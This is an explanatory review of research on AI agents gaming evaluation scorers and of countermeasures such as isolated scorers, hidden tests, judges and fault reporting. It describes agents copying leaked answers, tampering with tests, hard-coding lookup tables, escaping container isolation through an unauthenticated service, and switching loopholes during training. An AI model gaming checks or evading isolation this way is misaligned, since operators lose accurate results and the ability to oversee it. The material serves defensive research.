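The experiments used a scripted agent that always tried both attacks, to find out what was possible. They also used language models that were told to improve the metric, with no suggestion to cheat.

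| What was locked | Scripted attack on the scoring code succeeded | Scripted use of test data succeeded | Unscripted runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 of 240 | 240 of 240 | 50% |
| Scoring code | 0 of 240 | 240 of 240 | 0% |
| Test data | 240 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 50% |
| Both | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0% |

Each lock stopped one attack and had no effect on the other. All the gaming by the unscripted agents relied on changing the scoring code, so locking only the test data would have stopped none of it. Locking only the scoring code would have stopped all of it, but the operator would still have been exposed to any agent that tried to use the test data.

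The results are clear-cut partly because the script tried only two attacks and the locks targeted exactly those two. Atinafu and Cohen did not test agents that tamper with the training data or break out of the operating system's restrictions. Another limitation is that their unscripted agents used small models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

Locking both parts added about 2% to the median running time when the agent made no changes to the project. With ordinary agents it added 25% to 31%, because they triggered more rounds of evaluation, each with its own trusted calculation.

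### Thirteen models in a hardened environment

Thaman tested more capable agents on tasks they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The tasks involved processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged data sets. Some stood alone, and others formed chains of up to seven steps, with each step relying on earlier results.

Fixed rules searched the record of each run for exploits, such as reading the scorer's private files, editing a checking script or inventing an intermediate result to skip a step. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

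The table shows the share of runs with an exploit. The harder tasks offer the same shortcuts as the easier ones, but the honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
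| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier. Small differences between them mean little, because each model attempted only 40 task instances and 35 chains. The increase in gaming on harder tasks is more convincing because it appears for every model, so an operator who sees no gaming on easy tasks can't assume there will be none on harder ones.

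How developers train a model also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and the same initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gamed more in all four kinds of task. Thaman notes that the models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning is the cause.

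Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways, testing each change alone and then all four together. Without hardening, 6.5% of runs contained an exploit. (This is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, perhaps because the comparison covers a different mix of tasks.) Moving the scorer outside the agent's environment, protecting its files and making it reject malformed output reduced the rate to 3.8%. Removing files that the agent did not need reduced it to 4.1%, checking that the agent had carried out each step reduced it to 4.4%, and randomising file names or intermediate results reduced it to 5.2%. All four changes together reduced it to 0.8%.

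The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after, which is encouraging because stricter controls could easily have broken honest solutions. But this does not show that the agents that would have cheated now solved their tasks honestly, because Thaman's scorer recalculated the answers on hidden data in both environments, so many fabricated results had never counted as successes.

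It is also unclear how isolated the scorer was before the hardening. Thaman says that the standard procedure scores outside the agent's environment, but also that the unhardened version kept its scoring scripts beside the agent's files, and lists an outside scorer among the improvements. If the final scoring always happened outside, the 6.5% is gaming that an isolated scorer did not prevent, and most of the improvement came from the other changes.

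### Attacking the scorer again after moving it

These three studies can't be combined into one figure for how much gaming isolation removes. Zheng and colleagues cover the widest range of real weaknesses, but only infer what each measure would have done. Atinafu and Cohen show cause and effect, but only for two attacks and with weak agents. Thaman observes capable agents in a changed environment, but some of the changes went beyond isolation.

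In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved each task's scorer into a separate sandbox, which received only a list of declared outputs, and then attacked the tasks again. Strong models had three attempts at each task and were told to pass without doing the work. Another model checked whether each pass was really an exploit.

The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 gamed at least once. SETA is a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks.

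| Benchmark | Tasks | Shared environment | Separate scorer | Separate scorer whose code the agent could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 53 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 98.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 102 | 87.3% | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| SETA | 155 | 99.4% | 76.8% | 98.1% |

Isolating the scorer helped most on KernelBench, where the researchers also moved the timer, a common target, out of the agent's process. On SETA, more than three quarters of the tasks remained open to attack.

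One reason is that the first list of declared outputs was deliberately generous and typically included the agent's whole working folder. In one task, the agent had to repair a function in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The scorer ran in a fresh container but received the entire project folder, including test files the agent could replace, so the agent could still send it almost anything.

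When Opus 5 could read the scoring code, isolating the scorer barely changed how many tasks it gamed. It could see from the code which checks to satisfy, and most scorers had a fault that it could exploit through a permitted submission. Anyone can read the scoring code of a public benchmark, so the last column may be more relevant if an agent can find that code or already knows it from training.

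These agents were told to cheat, so the percentages measure how vulnerable the tasks are to a determined attacker. They can't be compared directly with Thaman's, which measure how often agents cheat without being asked. A low rate in Thaman's tests could mean that a model rarely looks for exploits, even if many exist.

### Do agents switch routes or give up?

Some agents do the work when a shortcut is removed. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file in the scorer's metadata that listed the answers and copied them, using two tool calls in total. When Thaman removed that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

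Thaman's overall figures also suggest that switching between exploits was limited. The reductions from the four hardening measures applied separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for all four together. If agents had simply moved to another exploit whenever one was blocked, each measure would have achieved little alone, and the separate reductions would have added up to less than the combined one. The measures must overlap, since more than one of them blocks some exploits, and this overlap could hide some switching.

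Atinafu and Cohen's agents did not switch methods either. When a clean copy of the scoring code made their tampering useless, none of them tried to use the test data, although they still could have. This is weak evidence that agents give up when one method is blocked, because such small models may not have realised that their tampering had failed or that there was another way to cheat.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that worked around its access restrictions while planning city districts in the computer game Civilization VI. The agent ran under an unprivileged account, and the system refused its attempt to open a locked folder of reference material. It then explored its environment and found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password. It used this service to place a file in a results folder that its own account could not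 write to.

The agent had broken through the isolation, but the scorer rejected the file and gave no credit. The weakness was in the platform rather than the task's files, so other benchmarks on the same platform would share it. Their authors could not have found it by inspecting their own tasks.

Closing the known routes stops an agent instructed to game the scorer only until it finds new ones. Zeng and colleagues gave some attackers a list of publicly documented exploits. With the list, GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 99.0% of the Terminal-Bench tasks before the scorer was isolated and 4.9% afterwards. Without the list, the rate after isolation was higher, at 31.4%, probably because the list had directed the model towards routes that no longer worked.

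They also had a weaker model attack each scorer repeatedly, while another copy, the fixer, repaired the flaws these attacks exposed. On the Astropy task, the fixer first restricted the submission to the one file that needed repair. The attacker then disabled a comparison function in a library that the tests used. The fixer replaced the function, and the attacker overwrote the replacement. In later attacks, the attacker invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the test run early, and the fixer made another repair each time.

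Up to 15 rounds of accumulated repairs reduced the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that Opus 5 gamed from 47.1% to 17.6%, and none of its three attempts on the Astropy task succeeded. With access to the scoring code, it still gamed 71.6% of the tasks.

Training pushes a model towards whichever exploit still works, even if nobody tells it to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using a test-based reward with three known loopholes. When about 40% of the model's solutions were gaming the reward, they copied the model and continued training each copy with two of the loopholes closed.

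Closing two of the three loopholes did little to reduce gaming, because in each copy the model switched to the one that remained. That loophole accounted for 85% to 91% of the gaming. After 60 more training steps, 49% to 61% of solutions used it, depending on which one the researchers had left open. In the original run, with all three open, gaming levelled off at about 65%.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated rule systems modelled on drug patents and credit cards. The simulation repeatedly added rules against loopholes that a model had exploited, but the model kept finding loopholes throughout 100 rounds of training. Its later solutions often kept the old exploit while appearing to comply with the wording of the new rules. This continued unless a new rule repaired the reward itself.

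A search loop is more like this training than like a single evaluation, because selection can move the loop to an open loophole even if no agent notices that another has closed. In Thaman's tests, no agent's score affected what came next, so we can infer little about search loops from the low rate of switching there.

Beigi and colleagues also continued training one copy of the model with a reward based on the complete tests, so that gaming was no longer rewarded. Within 20 steps, gaming fell from 40% to 6% of solutions. It later fell to 3%, while fully correct solutions recovered to almost half. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, gaming rose to a quarter of solutions within another 22 steps, compared with 164 steps originally. An operator who repairs a scorer and later adds a faulty test may therefore see gaming return much faster than it first appeared.

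## Which further checks catch what isolation misses?

An isolated scorer may give full marks to both a real sorting program and a table of stored answers. To tell them apart, an operator needs other evidence, such as a second set of tests or a record of how the agent reached its result. The operator can also try to prevent gaming by telling the agent what is off limits or by giving it a way to report a broken task. Researchers have tried all of these methods, and each has failed in some setting.

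### The gap between two sets of tests

In the sorting example, the loop selects programs by their results on 100 hidden lists. The operator could keep another 100 lists that play no part in the selection and compare the two results:

gap = share passed on the first set − share passed on the second set

A program that sorts should do about equally well on the first 100 lists and the second 100, while one that has stored the answers to the first 100 will fail most of the second. But if a program sorts 90% of all lists correctly, chance alone gives the gap between its two scores a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points could be luck.

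*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. It used 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. Each visible test exercises one feature. The hidden tests combine those features, as a real user would, and require nothing beyond the written specification. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

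One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each input in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search loop had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The loop chose the table because it selected by the visible tests.

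Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, found much less benefit from hidden tests, because a model judge caught most of the gaming without them. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, with the tests in a folder that the agent could read and edit. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. Across three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were gaming, and three were rough shortcuts, which the researchers count separately. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed a special case.

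The hidden tests also missed some shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general. One shortcut in the study tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, guessing that most of the large tests had that answer. If such a guess is right for the visible tests, it is probably right for a random sample of the same tests.

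This accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Gabor and colleagues drew the visible and hidden tests from one pool, so neither set covers anything the pool misses. Such a split mainly catches programs that depend on the particular cases the agent saw, and these were rare. On problems with sound tests, the three agents hard-coded answers in 0% to 2.1% of runs. Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones, and these exposed faults that more tests of single features would have missed. In the sorting example, a second random sample of short lists would not reveal a program that fails on long ones.

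A random split can still work well where agents often memorise the answers. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks, left the correct answers to a public test in the agent's folder, and kept asking for a higher public score. The agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying them or training on them. In a smaller trial on census data, all ten runs reached 100% on the public test but averaged about 81% on 200 private examples.

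The size of the gap between public and private scores does not show how serious the gaming was. On a task about rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00, but its private score was still 0.97 because ordinary methods already do that well. Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the answers on a task about locating characters in old Japanese documents, where its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.00.

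A gap between visible and hidden test scores does not prove intent either. One database program in SpecBench passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that handled different commands did not share information. Zhao and colleagues count every gap as reward hacking, but they say this agent was not gaming the tests deliberately and deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models had larger gaps in their study, whereas Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited the public answers more often. The results may differ because a weak model can fail to connect the parts of a large program without trying to cheat.

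The main drawback of a good second set of tests is the work of writing it. SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task, and each task includes a reference program to show that an honest solution can pass them all.

### Examining how the agent reached its result

Reading the code of that C compiler shows that it is a table of stored answers. In EvilGenie, model judges read each problem and the agent's final program, then classified the program as gaming, a rough shortcut or an honest attempt. The researchers compared these classifications with their own review of the submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no gaming and wrongly flagged one submission, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. On the nine problems with faulty tests, each model missed two cases of gaming and wrongly flagged two submissions.

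These figures are based on very few cases. Only 12 of the 308 submissions were gaming, so GPT-5 missed a sixth of them by missing two. The researchers reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged, spot-checked a few others, and assumed the rest were honest. Gaming that every method missed would therefore not count as an error.

Chen and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.4, on a larger sample. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 rounds of work. It missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged two, so the true number of exploitative runs is probably higher than 403. To save money, they had a smaller model read every round first and sent only the suspicious ones to GPT-5.4.

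Model judges may do worse on other kinds of work than on contest programs, which are short and usually reveal their method in the code. Gabor and colleagues point out that another team's judges were much less accurate on large software projects. A judge that sees only the final answer also can't tell whether an agent downloaded it, as one agent did with the customer records.

BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' system, therefore keeps a log outside the agent's control. The log records which protected files became visible, what the agent changed and submitted, what the scorer read, and where the score came from. Fixed rules check these events, and then several models each examine one part of the evidence, such as the submission or the network requests. The possible verdicts are that the run was clean, that the task had an opening the agent did not use, that the agent tried or used a forbidden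 route, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

The researchers tested it on 144 runs, some honest and some replayed exploits. It reached a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It wrongly flagged three honest runs and classified two exploits as unused openings, but it never classified an exploit as clean. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%.

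For comparison, a model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the gaming and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs as gaming. The difference between 96% and 36% overstates the value of the records, because the second test used a separate, smaller sample and did not let the model answer "inconclusive". BenchShield's models also read the submissions, so the records alone did not produce the 96%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so something in the transcripts must have misled the model in the second test.

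The rule-based part of BenchShield takes under two minutes and needs no model. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, and an operator first has to convert the task to run on the evaluation software that BenchShield is built on.

### Telling the agent what is off limits

A warning in the instructions is easy to add. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how much it helps. They added a folder called "admin", which contained the reference solution and the tests, to each of 89 command-line tasks and logged every access to those files. They then ran five models with five versions of the instructions, from no warning to an explicit ban. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

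| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

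Even the vaguest warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the models accessed the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed them more often with that warning. In one run, it considered whether the reference solution was the forbidden vulnerability and concluded that copying the solution was legitimate problem-solving.

Roth and colleagues regard the vaguest warning as the most realistic because operators rarely know which loopholes exist. An operator who knows about a leaked folder can delete it. A model can also interpret a precise ban too literally. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, it ran the programs inside, reasoning that the ban might cover only reading.

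The rates without a warning are hard to interpret as cheating because the folder's notice describes the files but does not forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Chen and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions matters. In a small experiment, agents given no reminder exploited the public answers in all 12 runs. Telling agents to treat those answers as part of a held-out test reduced this to nine of 12 runs, and explicitly banning use of the answers for training, tuning or direct prediction reduced it to one. The user's tone also affected how soon agents cheated, with the first exploit coming in about round 20 on average under mild encouragement and about round 4 under insistent demands for a higher score.

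An operator can also catch gaming by planting files that no honest solution needs and instructing agents not to open them. Any logged access is then strong evidence that an agent broke the rules. Checking the log takes fewer resources than asking a judge and gives more certain evidence, but it misses agents that game the scorer by another route.

A low gaming rate on one such test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four models on several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often, but it gamed the least on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task. None of the four gamed more than 2% of the EvilGenie problems.

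### A permitted way to report a broken task

Instructions leave an agent in a difficult position if a correct solution cannot pass the tests. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) used the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests to find out whether agents would report the fault if they had a proper way to do so. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each condition, giving 360 runs per condition. A run counted as gaming if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files.

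| What the agent was given | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against gaming | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faults | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% |
| Both the tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never gamed. The other two were Gemini models, and for one of them either measure alone made gaming more common. Using both measures did not reduce the share of problems the agents solved, which was 52.5% with both and 50.6% with neither, according to validators that did not rely on the faulty tests. The cost per run did not change detectably.

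The reports were also useful to the operator. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual fault, and only two came from runs that also involved gaming. In the two conditions with the tool, a monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the fault in 38.2% of runs. Adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

Agents often noticed faults in the tests but did not mention them in their submitted answers, where they could have done so without a special tool. Across all conditions, the monitor found concerns about the tests in the reasoning or comments of 44.3% of runs, but only 11.8% of submissions mentioned any.

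Gomez limited the experiment to nine problems from one benchmark and to models that gamed at least 8% of the time without any help. The tool's instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, which may account for part of the effect. The strict definition of gaming included runs that changed a test file but submitted a correct program, and these made up 70 of the 193 gaming runs in the four main conditions.

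In a search loop, an honest report can put an agent at a disadvantage. If one version reports a faulty test and fails it while another passes by cheating, the loop will build on the version that cheated. The operator therefore has to check the report, withdraw the faulty test for every version and rescore the archive. If reports earned points, agents could gain by filing false ones. Gomez cites research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

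### When a check becomes another score to game

Suppose a judge catches nine cheats in ten, and a search loop discards every version that the judge flags. If the judge's mistakes are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first 22 cheats gets through. Once the loop builds on that version, its descendants inherit the cheat that the judge missed. The archive then contains mostly cheats of the kind that the judge misses, even though the judge may still catch nine in ten of the cheats in its original test set.

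The same can happen in training, where an agent that earns more reward by avoiding detection becomes better at avoiding it. Gomez mentions the related risk that monitoring an agent's written reasoning may encourage the agent to obscure it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector failed in a similar way once the detector's result was used as the score.

Zhao and colleagues gave the agent additional visible tests that combine several features, as the hidden tests do, and measured the gap again on the same hidden set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that richer tests help when the agent can do the work and lacks only a signal to do it, but can backfire when the work is too hard. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap either.

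It is safer for a loop to discard versions based on an outside log of opened files than on a judge's opinion, because the log is harder to evade. An agent can stay out of the log only by leaving the forbidden file alone or finding a route that the log does not cover, but it may only have to write code that looks innocent to avoid a judge's suspicion.

Limiting score queries only slows the leakage of hidden test answers. If the operator can also replace the tests regularly, leaked answers to the old ones are no longer useful.

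### The sorting loop with these checks in place

Suppose the sorting loop produces 20 versions in each of 60 rounds, or 1,200 in all. Before it starts, the operator tests the scorer on programs that should fail: one that returns an empty list, one that crashes, one that never finishes and one that returns the right numbers in the wrong order. The operator also writes a slow but correct sorting program, which can supply the right answers for any number of new lists.

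| Step | What the operator checks | What the loop learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a version | Outside logs show which files it opened and which network requests it made | Only that a version which broke a rule gets no score |
| The scorer runs the version | It sorts the 100 fixed lists in a separate process, and unreadable output fails | The number of lists it passed |
| The loop picks parents for the next round | The best versions also sort 200 new lists of other kinds | Which versions may become parents |
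| A judge reads two versions per round | The top scorer and one chosen at random | Nothing |
| The loop ends | The winner sorts 1,000 lists that no earlier step has used | Nothing |

The instructions forbid the agent to look for the tests or their answers, and they explain how to report a fault to a person. If a list has a wrong answer attached, that person corrects it and rescores every version in the archive.

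The 100 fixed lists let the loop compare versions from different rounds, but their scores gradually reveal what the lists contain. The 200 new lists, which the operator discards after each round, guard against a version that exploits this. They include long lists, lists with many repeated numbers and lists already in order. A version cannot become a parent if its success rate on the new lists is more than 15 percentage points below its rate on the fixed lists. If a version sorts 62% of both kinds correctly, this gap has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone, so the rule would rarely block it.

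An honest version that can't yet handle long lists may also fail this rule. Because the rule influences selection, the loop could come to favor programs that exploit something all the new lists share. If none of the lists has more than 1,000 numbers, for example, a program that breaks down beyond that length could pass every round. The final 1,000 lists should therefore include kinds that no earlier step has used.

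The judge's verdicts go only to the operator, who can pause the loop. If a flagged version did cheat, the operator repairs the scorer, moves the version to a store that agents can't read, and rescores the rest of the archive. The loop then continues with the repaired scorer but gets no information about why the judge flagged the version. Two reviews per round come to 120 in all. If each costs as much as BenchShield's full check, the total is $600 to $1,200, compared with $6,000 to $12,000 for reviewing every version. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest submissions, and at that rate the operator would investigate about one false alarm.

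If the winner correctly sorts all 1,000 final lists, the operator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of lists drawn in the same way. If the winner fails and the operator restarts the loop, the final lists have influenced the search, so the next winner needs new ones. The slow sorting program can produce the correct answers for the new lists with almost no extra work. For a task such as repairing a web server, someone would have to write the new tests by hand.
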